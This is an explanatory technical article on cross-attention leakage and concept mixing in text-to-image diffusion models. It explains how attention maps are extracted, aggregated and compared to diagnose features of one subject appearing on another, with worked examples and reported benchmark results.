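# Cross-attention leakage and concept mixing in text-to-image diffusion models

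## How a prompt's words reach regions of an image

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Stable Diffusion and FLUX are two well-known families of these models. They usually handle a single subject well but often make mistakes with two or more, especially when the subjects look alike. *DeLeaker* (Ventura, Toker and colleagues, 2025) includes an image that FLUX made for a cow and a horse on a farm, in which the horse's ears and mouth look partly like a cow's. Concept mixing is the general name for such results, where features or attributes of one subject appear on another.

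The fault can begin in several parts of the model, and the finished image may look much the same whichever part caused it. Finding the source requires tracing the prompt's words through the model to the small squares of the image they affect.

### From noise to a picture

Generation starts from a grid of random numbers. At each step, the network takes the current grid, the prompt and the current noise level, and estimates the noise in the grid. A fixed rule removes part of that noise, and the next step starts from the result. After a few dozen steps, the grid has become a clean image. The network learns to estimate noise by training on real images with noise added, minimizing the squared difference between the true noise and its estimate. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a newer method, rectified flow, which joins each image to its noise by a straight line and trains the network to predict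 the direction along that line. In *ConceptAttention*, Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) still call these diffusion models for convenience, and the difference doesn't affect how attention works.

The numbers in the grid represent a compressed version of the image rather than pixel colours. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the work behind Stable Diffusion, an encoder compresses images into a smaller grid called the latent. Denoising happens there, and a decoder then expands the clean latent into pixels. Each position in the model's internal grid, called a patch, corresponds to a small square of the final picture. Stable Diffusion 3, introduced in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), makes these squares larger by merging every 2×2 block of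 latent positions into one patch. The medium-sized version of that model has 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches, according to *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). For a picture 1,024 pixels wide, each patch then covers 16 × 16 pixels, so an ear sixty pixels across is about four patches wide.

Another network, the text encoder, splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. CLIP, the encoder in the early Stable Diffusion models, always returns 77 vectors, one each for a start token, the prompt's tokens, an end token, and the padding tokens that fill any remaining positions. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium appends 256 more vectors from a second encoder, T5, for a total of 333, however short the prompt is.

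The image network treats these extra tokens like any word. Each CLIP token takes in only the tokens before it, so the end token, which comes after all the words, carries content from the prompt. *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-Based Image Editing* traces misplaced edits to attributes that accumulate in the end token. Some recent systems replace CLIP and T5 with a large vision-language model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) study one of them, Qwen-Image, in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*. Qwen-Image's encoder wraps the prompt in a chat template, so five formatting tokens follow the words into the image network.

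Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced a way to strengthen the prompt's influence in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At every step, the model makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the combined estimate as (empty-prompt estimate) + s × (prompted estimate − empty-prompt estimate), where the guidance scale s is at least 1. A larger s amplifies everything the prompt contributed, including any errors.

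### Attention as a weighted average

Inside the network, words influence patches through attention. The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer architecture:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each query or key vector. Each position that receives information has a query, and each position that can supply information has a key and a value, which is the content it contributes. The dot product of a query and a key is a score, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would make the softmax's gradients extremely small, which would hinder learning.

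In the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion, the image patches supply the queries and the text tokens supply the keys and values. Take a single patch and write s₁, s₂, … sₙ for its scores with the n text tokens, after the division. Then

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

output for the patch = the sum, over all tokens, of weight × value

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average. *Be Yourself* (Dahary, Patashnik and colleagues, 2024), a study of why similar subjects blend, also describes attention layers as averaging values by weights specific to each position. Softmax can make a token's weight small but never zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive.

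A mask excludes a token by adding −∞ to its score before the softmax, which makes the exponential zero. Vaswani and colleagues used masks to keep a language model from drawing on words it had not yet produced. *DCText* (2025) applies the same method to image models and writes the mask as the logarithm of a matrix of ones and zeros. Since log 1 is 0, a one leaves the score unchanged, while a zero gives −∞ and excludes the token.

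Each layer runs the operation in several parallel units called heads, each with its own learned matrices for computing queries, keys and values. A patch therefore has a separate row of weights for each head in each layer at each denoising step. A token's attention map is the grid formed by taking that token's weight from each patch's row.

### One patch in the dog's region

Suppose the prompt is "cat and dog", and consider one patch in the region where the dog is forming. Ignoring the start, end and padding tokens, suppose the patch's scores are 1 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "and". Their exponentials are 2.718, 7.389 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the first row below.

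| Case | Weight on "cat" | Weight on "dog" | Weight on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1, 2 and 0 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| Cat score raised to 1.8 | 0.419 | 0.512 | 0.069 |
| Scores 1, 2 and 0, with "cat" masked | 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 |

Even in the first case, "cat" contributes nearly a quarter of the average. When the cat score rises to 1.8, the two animals contribute almost equally, although the dog score has not changed. The weights have a fixed total, so the right word can get a low weight either because it matches poorly or because another word matches strongly.

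To illustrate the averaging, suppose each word's value is two invented numbers, one for cat features and one for dog features: (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (0, 0) for "and". The patch receives (0.245, 0.665) in the first case and (0.419, 0.512) in the second. Later layers then build on a vector partway between the two animals. The damage depends on the values as well as the weights. If "cat" and "dog" both contributed little more than "furry, four legs", their values would be nearly the same and the split between them would hardly matter. A word with a very short value vector also contributes little, even if its weight is large.

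The exponential makes it hard to remove an unwanted word by lowering its score gradually. With the other two scores fixed, the cat score would have to fall from 1 to about −2.5 before its weight dropped under 1 percent. Masking removes the weight immediately, but as the last row shows, it also raises the weights of the other tokens, including "and", in proportion to their previous values.

According to *MIFO* (2025), words with related meanings, such as "dog" and "cat", have similar keys. If the query from a patch in the dog's region is close to the key for "dog", it is also close to the key for "cat". The patch therefore scores high on both words and spreads its weight over them.

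### Separate layers and joint attention

Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL are U-Net models. A U-Net shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it, and it has two kinds of attention layer. Cross-attention works as in the example. Self-attention uses the same formula but takes queries, keys and values all from the image, so each patch averages information from other patches. Both occur at several resolutions. Google's Imagen, for example, makes a 64 × 64 image with one network and enlarges it with two more. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022), which edits pictures by manipulating cross-attention maps, lists text-conditioned layers in the first network at 32, 16 and 8 positions a side. Dahary and colleagues build on an earlier finding that the inner, lower-resolution layers of a U-Net govern what a subject is and its shape, while the outer layers govern style and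 surface.

In a U-Net model, the text encoder runs once, and every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors at every denoising step. Each layer has its own matrices for turning those vectors into keys and values.

Esser and colleagues judged this fixed input less than ideal and built Stable Diffusion 3 around a single shared operation, joint attention. Text tokens and image patches form one sequence, and every member of the sequence has a query, a key and a value. FLUX works the same way. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium the sequence has 4,096 + 333 = 4,429 members, so one head in one layer computes almost 20 million weights. The matrix of weights falls into four blocks:

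| Position that receives (query) | Position that supplies (key, value) | U-Net counterpart | Label in Shin and colleagues | Label in Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image patch | Text token | Cross-attention | T2I | I2T |
| Image patch | Image patch | Self-attention | I2I | I2I |
| Text token | Image patch | None | I2T | T2I |
| Text token | Text token | None | T2T | T2T |

Shin and colleagues name a block by the direction information travels, while Li and colleagues put the query first, so "T2I" means opposite things in the two papers. Under either label, the block in which patches take information from text corresponds to cross-attention. Shin and colleagues found that the two upper blocks behave much like their U-Net counterparts, and that each token in the text-to-text block draws mostly on itself.

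Text tokens also receive information through attention, so their vectors change from layer to layer. Helbling and colleagues emphasize that this differs from U-Net models. By the middle of the network, the vector at the position of "dog" contains information from other words and from image patches, possibly including patches of the cat, in addition to what the encoder put there. A map for "dog" in a late layer is therefore a map for this altered vector.

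Words also share attention weight with patches. If the patch in the dog's region also attends to another dog patch with a score of 2 and a cat patch with a score of 1, the weights become 0.128 for the word "cat", 0.348 for "dog", 0.047 for "and", 0.348 for the dog patch and 0.128 for the cat patch. Information about the cat can now arrive through both the word "cat" and the cat patch. Masking only the word raises the weight on the cat patch to 0.147.

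In real models, image patches can give far more attention to other patches than to the prompt's words. Li and colleagues measured this in Qwen-Image on 553 short prompts from GenEval, a standard test set. Averaged over layers, heads and steps, the prompt's words received 0.046 of the patches' attention and the five template tokens 0.19, which leaves about three quarters for other patches. A word's map in a joint-attention model may therefore be faint everywhere even when nothing is wrong, and comparing its raw brightness with that of a U-Net map would be misleading.

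Diffusion transformers differ in how they connect text and image. Stable Diffusion 3 uses separate learned weights for text and image throughout and joins the two sequences only for the attention operation. Shin and colleagues count 19 blocks of this kind in FLUX, followed by 38 in which text and image share one set of weights. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium adds an extra self-attention for image patches alone in its first 13 blocks. The PixArt models are also transformers, but they keep the older, one-way cross-attention. Knowing that a model is a transformer is therefore not enough to tell which kind of attention map it can yield.

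A prompt's influence can also spread through an image outside attention. U-Nets contain convolutions, which combine each position with its neighbours and can move features across the border between two animals. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) points out that in joint-attention models, everything outside attention handles each token separately, so features cannot spread this way. But Helbling and colleagues describe another route in these models, through layers that rescale the features of all patches using a single CLIP vector for the whole prompt. That vector bypasses the attention matrix, so no attention map will show its effect.

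### Kinds of failure in the picture

Dahary and colleagues illustrate three failures with one prompt each. In neglect, a subject in the prompt is missing from the image, as with "A ginger kitten and a gray puppy". In wrong attribute binding, the subjects appear but a property is applied to the wrong one, as can happen with "A spotted lizard and a blue fruit". In subject fusion, two subjects merge into a single larger one, as with "A watercolor painting and a marble statue".

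In a fourth kind of failure, both subjects appear in the image, but features of one show up on the other. When Dahary and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a kitten and a puppy, the puppy had the raised ears and triangular nose of a kitten. These features came from what the model associates with kittens in general, not from a misplaced adjective in the prompt. This kind of leakage happens mainly between subjects that resemble each other.

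Other papers classify these errors differently. *CoBind* (2026) separates attribute swaps, in which two objects exchange properties, from cases where one property appears on several objects. *Chain-of-Image Generation* (2025) uses the term "entity collapse" for errors that occur when a prompt asks for several people or things of one kind with different attributes, such as four airmen of whom one smiles and one wears glasses. The image may merge some of them, misassign their attributes or give all of them the same one.

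Neglect and fusion are easy to confuse because both leave the picture one subject short. In fusion, the remaining subject has some feature of the missing one. If the prompt asks for a cat and a dog, a plain dog is neglect and a dog with a cat's muzzle is fusion. Neglect on its own is the only one of the four kinds that is not concept mixing.

### Leakage and concept mixing

Papers use "leakage" both for something that happens inside the model and for something visible in the image. *Dynamic Prompt Learning* (2023) uses "cross-attention leakage" for attention maps that spill from an object onto the background or other objects. *MIFO* also locates "semantic leakage" in the attention weights. In *DifFRACT* (2026), "color leakage" means failing to give a red apple and a blue cup the right colours, and *CoBind*'s "attribute leakage" is also visible in the image. Ventura and colleagues define semantic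 leakage as a transfer of features in the generated output, but describe their method as suppressing leakage between entities in the attention scores. Dahary and colleagues also use both senses.

Using "leakage" for both the horse's ears and the weight on "cow" makes it seem true by definition that the weight explains the ears, but whether it does still has to be tested. From here on, *leakage* means only that information about one subject reaches the region or the representation of another inside the model, and *concept mixing* means only the visible result.

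Leakage and concept mixing can each occur without the other. Softmax gives the word "cat" some weight at every patch in the dog's region unless the word is masked, so every image with two subjects has at least a trace of leakage, including images that come out well. Some sharing of information between regions is useful. Ventura and colleagues note that two animals can only hug or push each other convincingly if their regions share information, and Dahary and colleagues add that drawing on similar patches elsewhere in the image helps in denoising each patch.

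Mixing can occur even when the cross-attention maps of the two nouns look clean. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (Polaczek, Kraicer and colleagues, 2026) lists the causes that earlier work has proposed for prompts such as a striped cat next to a spotted dog: attention layers that blend visually similar subjects, a conflict between the user's layout and the one the starting noise tends to produce, end-token vectors that gather attributes from the whole prompt, and attention scores that go to the wrong subject. Several of these can affect the same image. Dahary and colleagues found that in U-Net models, leakage through cross-attention and leakage through self-attention reinforce each other, and that fixing only one does not keep the subjects separate.

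## Extracting a map for each word

Checking whether "cat" leaked into the dog's region requires a single map for "cat", but a diffusion model produces thousands of small maps for every token. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 128 cross-attention heads in 16 layers, so 50 denoising steps produce 6,400 maps for "cat", each a grid of weights. Extraction reduces these to one map, and which maps are kept and how they are combined affects whether any leakage is visible.

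*What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu et al., 2022) sets out the basic procedure, called diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM), which was developed on Stable Diffusion 2.0. Later work has revised which attention heads to include, and joint-attention models need different ways of reading the attention weights.

### Recording the weights

Many attribution methods measure how an output responds to small changes in an input. Tang and colleagues decided against this approach. Computing the responses with gradients would require a backward pass for every pixel through all the denoising steps. Changing the input slightly and comparing the results was also unworkable, because even minor changes produced very different images in their pilot experiments. Attention weights need no extra runs because the model already computes them.

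To record the attention weights, a program copies the softmax output of every cross-attention layer at every step. Many libraries use fused attention routines, which compute a layer's output without storing the weights, so the program may first have to switch to a plain implementation. With classifier-free guidance, the model runs both with and without the prompt at each step, and the program has to keep only the weights from the run with the prompt. The other run has a padding token in the position of "cat", so averaging the two would dilute the map.

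*DreamReader*, a toolkit by Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), lets users choose which module, layer, head and timestep to record. It also logs the model version, random seed and recording sites, so users can repeat an extraction exactly.

Extracting these maps requires the model's weights. Tang and colleagues worked on Stable Diffusion because Google and OpenAI had withheld the weights of Imagen and DALL-E 2, and users still can't get attention maps from a model that runs only on a company's servers. They can add noise to a picture from a closed model and run the noisy picture through an open one, but the resulting maps show how the open model matches words to that picture, which may have little to do with how the closed model made it.

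### Combining the grids into one map

The recorded grids differ in size. For a 512-pixel image in Stable Diffusion 1 or 2, the finest cross-attention layers have 64 × 64 positions and the coarsest has 8 × 8, so one position in the coarsest layer covers a square 64 pixels wide. DAAM enlarges every grid to the size of the image by bicubic interpolation, which fits a smooth surface through neighbouring values, and then adds them up:

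Dₖ(x, y) = sum, over all steps, layers and heads, of the enlarged weight for word k at (x, y)

Some later papers average the grids instead. That only divides the whole map by a constant, so the pattern is the same.

To turn the map into a mask with a definite edge, DAAM applies a threshold τ between 0 and 1:

maskₖ(x, y) = 1 if Dₖ(x, y) ≥ τ × (the largest value of Dₖ), and 0 otherwise

With τ = 0.4, the mask keeps every pixel whose value is at least 40 percent of the map's peak. Since each map has its own peak, each word has its own cut-off. If the map for "dog" peaks at 0.50 and the map for "cat" at 0.05, the cut-offs are 0.20 and 0.02. A pixel with 0.30 for "dog" and 0.03 for "cat" then falls inside both masks, although the weight on "dog" is ten times as large. This overlap is poor evidence that the two words competed for the pixel.

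### How closely DAAM maps match objects

Tang and colleagues tested the masks by comparing them with hand-drawn outlines. They generated 100 images from captions in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and another 100 from captions with the nouns randomly swapped. They used the swapped captions to check whether the maps still worked for scenes the model had probably never seen in training. Two annotators outlined every countable noun that appeared in the images, and the researchers computed the overlap (IoU) between each outline and the matching mask.

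They ran the same test on several segmenters, programs that divide a picture into labelled regions. Mask2Former and CLIPSeg learned from labelled outlines, while STEGO did not. The table gives mean IoU in percent, with τ = 0.4 for DAAM.

| Method | COCO captions, COCO's 80 classes | COCO captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, COCO's 80 classes | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |
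| CLIPSeg | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
| DAAM | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| STEGO | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| Whole image as the mask | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |

DAAM scored between 57.9 and 64.8 on the COCO classes at thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The supervised models scored much higher on the classes they were trained on, but unlike DAAM, Mask2Former fails on other nouns. DAAM has an advantage in the comparison with STEGO because it is given the nouns in the prompt.

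An IoU of 65 percent leaves enough error to matter when studying leakage. If the mask and the object have the same area, about 21 percent of the mask lies off the object, possibly on the neighbouring animal. A thin band of "cat" along the dog's edge may therefore be ordinary imprecision in the mask.

Outlines can only be used to check maps of things with edges, so Tang and colleagues also asked people to judge the maps for other kinds of words. They drew 200 words from each of 14 parts of speech and generated an image and a map for each word. Three people rated how well the highlighted area reflected the word, on a scale from "bad" to "excellent". After the researchers removed words that a rater had found too abstract, such as "the", six parts of speech had enough ratings to analyse. Nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives averaged around "good", and numerals and adverbs were closer to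 "fair". These ratings show only that the maps are plausible, because, as the researchers concede, a map for "quickly" might explain "running" just as well.

### Which heads to include

DAAM adds up all the heads with equal weight. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, found that different heads respond to different kinds of content. They listed 34 visual concepts, such as animals, colour, material and furniture, with ten example words for each. While Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated an image, they took one word per concept and computed how strongly the image patches would attend to each of the 34 words in each head. At every step, they averaged these weights over the patches and recorded which concept scored highest in each head. With 2,100 images and 50 steps, this gave 105,000 results per head. A concept's counts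 across all the heads, rescaled, form its head relevance vector.

They counted votes instead of adding weights because the scale of the scores varies widely between heads. Before the softmax, the average size of the scores was 8.1 times as large in one head as in another. In the "cat and dog" example, the scores were 1 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "and". Multiplying them by 4 gives "dog" 98 percent of the weight, while dividing them by 2 gives it 51 percent. A plain sum would therefore combine sharply contrasting weights from heads with large scores and nearly equal weights from heads with small scores. DAAM's sum should have the same imbalance, since it adds the weights directly.

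To test the vectors, Park and colleagues weakened heads one after another by multiplying their weights for the prompt's words by −2. One image of a copper object lost its copper look after they weakened the 11 heads most relevant to material. When they started with the least relevant heads, the copper look remained until they had weakened 71. They measured this difference as the area between two curves of image-text similarity, one for each order. The area averaged 10.1 over six concepts, compared with 0.6 for random orders. The pattern also appeared in Stable Diffusion XL, which has 1,300 cross-attention heads. The vectors changed little from one denoising step to another.

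Two years later, members of the same group used the vectors to extract maps. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) generated 100 pictures of single animals with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They averaged the attention maps from only the heads most relevant to animals and compared the resulting masks with outlines from Grounded-SAM, an automatic segmenter. The table gives mean IoU in percent.

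| Heads averaged | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 (DAAM) | 74.90 | 75.40 | 62.61 |
| 20 most relevant | 74.36 | 70.01 | 53.86 |
| 30 most relevant | 76.98 | 77.65 | 67.85 |
| 40 most relevant | 76.69 | 74.12 | 63.15 |
| 30 least relevant | 66.54 | 61.72 | 46.49 |

The 30 most relevant heads beat the full set by about two points at the best threshold, but this gain is sensitive to the number of heads. With 20 heads the method does worse than DAAM at every threshold, and with 40 it does worse at τ = 0.4. The researchers chose 30 using the same 100 images on which they reported the improvement, so part of it may not carry over to other images. The much larger gap between the most and least relevant heads is better evidence that heads differ.

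Head selection may help more with concept mixing when the confused concepts belong to different categories. "Cat" and "dog" both belong to the animal concept, so both words would use the same 30 heads. Selection could then remove background haze without helping to tell the two apart. Given a prompt about a mouse and other office objects on a desk, Stable Diffusion drew both a rodent and a computer mouse. With all heads, the map for "mouse" covered both. With the animal heads it covered only the rodent, and with the electronics heads it covered only the computer mouse.

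### Reading a map from joint attention

In a joint-attention model, the maps come from the block of the attention matrix where image patches are the queries and text tokens are the keys, which corresponds to cross-attention. Each column of this block, laid out as a grid, is the map for one token.

The opposite block, where text tokens are the queries, can also produce a map for each word. *Seg4Diff* (2025), a study of these models as segmenters, compared the two and found that maps with patches as queries covered objects more completely, while maps with text as queries tended to show only parts of an object or faint regions. The comparison was by eye, and the paper doesn't present it as proof, but it is consistent with the fact that only the block with patches as queries updates the patches that become the image.

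The next choice is whether to use the scores before the softmax or the weights after it. *Seg4Diff* tried both on Stable Diffusion 3, and the weights did better. On Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs with outlined objects, the weights reached a mean IoU of 89.0 and the scores 83.2. On objects from COCO, the figures were 61.8 and 55.1. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 lowered the results for the weights by less than a point on Pascal VOC and by almost five points on COCO.

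A map taken after the softmax can still be wrong if the program cuts out the text columns first and applies the softmax only to them, because the total then excludes the image patches. In the earlier example with two extra patches, this would raise the weight on "dog" from 0.348 to 0.665. The ratio between "dog" and "cat" stays the same, but the map no longer shows how much of the patch's attention went to other patches, which varies across the image.

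Some layers in these models give better maps than others, a difference that is lost when all the maps are added together, as in DAAM. *Seg4Diff* tested each layer of Stable Diffusion 3 and got the best masks from the middle of the network, especially layer 9. That layer's text values were also unusually large compared with its image values, so the words contributed strongly to its output. To test whether the layer mattered for the image, *Seg4Diff* blurred the attention weights across neighbouring text tokens, which changes how much each patch draws on each word but not its total attention to text. Blurring layer 9 produced images unrelated to the prompt, while blurring other layers mostly degraded the picture slightly and left its content intact. Layer 9 also stood out in Stable Diffusion 3.5, as did layers 12 and 17 in FLUX.

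Using a single layer, the method scored 89.2 on Pascal VOC with Stable Diffusion 3, 86.1 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 83.1 with FLUX. iSeg, an earlier method for Stable Diffusion 1.5 that also refines its maps with self-attention, scored 82.9. The test conditions were favourable because the images were real photographs with noise added, the prompt listed exactly the classes in each photograph, and the score left out the background. A prompt for a new image also has verbs, adjectives and filler words, and the subjects in a mixed image may not have clear outlines.

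Leakage can happen in a different layer from the one that separates objects best. Layer 9's clean masks help locate the dog, but if the dog's patches attend to "cat" in layer 5, the map from layer 9 may not show it. Finding leakage therefore requires saving the maps from every layer and using the layer with the cleanest masks to locate each subject.

The same applies to heads. In the layers that *Seg4Diff* singled out, individual heads covered separate parts of an object, such as a bear's ears or legs, and only their average outlined the whole animal. Averaging could therefore easily hide leakage that occurs only in a head covering the ears.

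### Comparing attention outputs instead of weights

ConceptAttention, by Helbling and colleagues, doesn't use the patches' attention weights as the map. The user lists single-token words to look for, which don't have to be in the prompt. The text encoder turns each word into a concept vector, and these vectors pass through FLUX alongside the prompt, using the network's existing learned matrices for text. At every layer, the concept vectors attend to the image patches and to each other. The patches and the prompt's tokens never attend to them, so adding them doesn't change the image.

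After each attention operation, every patch has an output vector oₓ and every concept has an output vector o_c. The map comes from the dot products of the two:

score of concept c at patch x = exp(oₓ · o_c) / (sum of exp(oₓ · o_j) over all concepts j in the list)

Averaging these scores over layers gives the final map. Helbling and colleagues evaluated it on photographs with noise added, using ImageNet-Segmentation, where most images have one central object, and Pascal VOC. Mean IoU in percent:

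| Method and model | ImageNet-Segmentation | Pascal VOC, one class per image | Pascal VOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.62 | 45.01 | not reported |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion XL | 64.56 | 55.95 | 10.97 |
| Raw attention weights, FLUX | 59.90 | 54.77 | 27.04 |
| ConceptAttention, FLUX | 71.04 | 76.45 | 51.39 |

The last column is the most relevant to concept mixing, and it has the widest gaps. DAAM's 10.97 is not directly comparable to the 58 to 65 percent in its original evaluation, where Tang and colleagues used images that the model had generated and scored each noun's mask separately. In the test with several classes, each patch goes to the word that scores highest, so a word with strong weights everywhere can take patches from all the others.

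The improvement over raw FLUX weights in the table may also be partly due to the choice of attention block. By the paper's formula, the raw weights come from the block with text as queries, which gave weaker maps in *Seg4Diff*'s comparison. The scores from *Seg4Diff* itself can't be used to check this, because they follow different rules for prompts and background.

More importantly, an attention weight measures how much of a word's value a patch received in one layer, while an output score measures how closely the patch's vector resembles the concept's vector. If the dog's muzzle scores high for "cat", the model represents that area as cat-like, but the resemblance could have come from the word "cat", from the cat's patches or from the CLIP vector that bypasses attention. ConceptAttention is therefore better at showing where cat features ended up than how they got there.

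Its scores also depend on the list of concepts. If the list contains only "cat" and "dog", the score for every patch of grass is divided between the two animals. Helbling and colleagues added general entries such as "background", "grass" and "sky" to cover those patches.

### Mistakes that change the picture

**Words split into several tokens.** The text encoder may split an unusual breed name into several tokens, and the first token's map alone can miss most of the animal. Both *Seg4Diff* and Park and colleagues average the maps of a word's tokens. Adding them instead would make words with many tokens look stronger than words with few. Stable Diffusion 3's text sequence includes each word twice, once from CLIP and once from T5, so "dog" has two sets of maps, and each needs checking. *Seg4Diff* avoided this by switching T5 off.

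Start, end, padding and template tokens aren't words, but they take up attention that would otherwise go to the prompt's words. In the "cat and dog" example, adding a start token with a score of 5 would cut the weight on "dog" from 0.665 to 0.046 and the weight on "cat" from 0.245 to 0.017. Both maps become fainter, although the ratio between them stays the same. If the start token's share varies over the image, the maps also change shape, and "dog" can look bright in some area only because the start token received less attention there. The effect can be large, as with the template tokens in Qwen-Image.

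Padding tokens can carry content. When *Seg4Diff* ran Stable Diffusion 3 with only padding in the text sequence, individual padding tokens attended to coherent regions, and different positions covered different objects or parts. The experiment doesn't show that padding does the same alongside a real prompt, but it is a reason to save the padding maps, especially when the word maps don't account for a feature in the image.

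**Faint maps that look strong.** Most plotting software scales each map to the full colour range, so the brightest patch looks equally bright for every word. Tang and colleagues warn about this in one of their figures, where the map for a comma looks vivid although its weights are weak. The scaling can also make a neglected subject appear to have its own region. Printing each map's maximum beside it, or drawing all the maps on one scale, avoids the problem.

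**Effect of the threshold.** One extremely bright patch raises the cut-off and can shrink a mask to almost nothing. Tang and colleagues found that their scores varied by only 3 to 6 points between thresholds, but in the test on single animals, DAAM lost almost 13 points when τ rose from 0.4 to 0.5. Helbling and colleagues instead cut each map at its mean when looking for a single object, which marks some patches even for a word with no clear location. *Seg4Diff* gives each patch to its highest-scoring word, so two words can never overlap and its masks cannot be used to measure overlap. Any claim about overlap should hold at several values of τ and be reported with the unthresholded weights.

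A coarse layer with an 8 × 8 grid can't show whether a dog's ear drew on "cat", since the ear may fit inside one position. Enlarging the map turns that position into a smooth blob that spreads over the head and whatever is next to it. Leaving out the coarse layers isn't a good general solution, though. Tang and colleagues found that including layers at every resolution improved the match with whole objects, and the inner layers of a U-Net help determine what a subject is. Keeping a separate map for each resolution preserves the information from both coarse and fine layers.

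**Averaging over steps.** Suppose a patch in the dog's region gives "cat" a weight of 0.4 during 5 of the 50 steps and 0.1 during the rest. The average is 0.13, which nearly hides the brief rise. Late steps are especially misleading, because the subjects' outlines have settled by then and a map can fit them regardless of what happened earlier. *Seg4Diff* located objects best at step 8 of 28, and Helbling and colleagues did so at a middle noise level, while DAAM benefited from including every step. A total over all steps is fine for finding the dog, but finding when "cat" entered its region requires separate maps for the early, middle and late steps.

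## Recognising leakage in the maps

When a generated dog has a cat's ears, one check is to measure how much the attention maps for "cat" and "dog" overlap. The "cat" map always extends into the dog's region to some extent, so the overlap needs to be compared with that in images without the fault. Even a large overlap may be a result of the mixing rather than its cause.

### Measuring the overlap of two maps

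Take a map with only 4 × 4 cells, and suppose a threshold has already turned the maps for "cat" and "dog" into masks:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | cat | cat | – | – |
| Row 2 | cat | both | dog | – |
| Row 3 | – | both | dog | – |
| Row 4 | – | both | – | – |

The "cat" mask covers 6 cells, the "dog" mask covers 5, and they share 3. Together they cover 6 + 5 − 3 = 8 cells, so the IoU is 3/8 = 0.375. The shared part is 3/6 = 0.5 of the "cat" mask and 3/5 = 0.6 of the "dog" mask.

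IoU measures how closely two masks coincide, from 0 when they don't overlap to 1 when they are identical. It treats both words alike, so it can't show that one mask lies inside the other, but the share of each mask covered by the other can. For example, a mask of 2 cells inside a mask of 10 has an IoU of 0.2, and so do two masks of 6 cells that overlap in 2. The shares are 1.0 and 0.2 in the nested case, and both 0.33 in the other. Nesting may mean that a small subject never got a region of its own.

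Larger masks also overlap more by chance. Masks of 6 and 5 cells placed at random on the grid would share about 1.9 cells on average, for an IoU of roughly 0.2. If each mask covered half the grid, the IoU would be about 0.33. Lowering the threshold enlarges both masks, so it can raise the overlap without any change in the model.

Some measures skip the threshold and use the weights directly. Agarwal, Karanam and colleagues (2023), in *A-STAR*, a method for prompts with several subjects, use

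soft overlap = (sum over patches of the smaller of the two weights) / (sum over patches of both weights)

Suppose one patch gives "cat" a weight of 0.6 and "dog" 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.4. The smaller weight from each patch adds up to 0.4 and all four weights add up to 1.4, so the soft overlap is about 0.29. Two identical maps score only 0.5 on this formula, because the denominator counts the shared weight twice. *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem* (Marioriyad, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2024) uses a different formula with the same maximum. Both papers call their measure IoU, but 0.4 on either scale is close to complete overlap, while an IoU of 0.4 between masks is moderate.

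Marioriyad and colleagues also measure the distance between the two maps' centres of mass. This works when each word has one compact region. But if two cats sit on either side of a dog, the centre of the "cat" map falls on the dog, and the distance is near zero even if the maps don't touch.

A single number also doesn't show where the overlap is. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (Xiao and Legrady, 2026) displays two pictures for each pair of words. One shows the smaller of the two weights at every patch, which is how much the words overlap there. The other shows the difference between the weights, which indicates where each word dominates. In the two-patch example, the shared weight is 0.2 at both patches, and the difference is +0.4 at one and −0.2 at the other. For a dog with a cat's ears, these pictures are more useful than the total, because even a small overlap matters if all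 of it is on the ears.

### How much overlap is normal

Tang and colleagues compared the masks of about 8,000 pairs of grammatically linked words, using images that Stable Diffusion 2.0 made from 1,000 COCO captions. The table gives some of their averages, in percent.

| Pair (first word, second word) | Share of first mask inside second | Share of second mask inside first | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
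| Unrelated words | 65.1 | 66.1 | 47.5 |
| Noun after "and", noun before it | 58.0 | 56.1 | 38.2 |
| Adjective, its noun | 62.4 | 77.6 | 51.1 |
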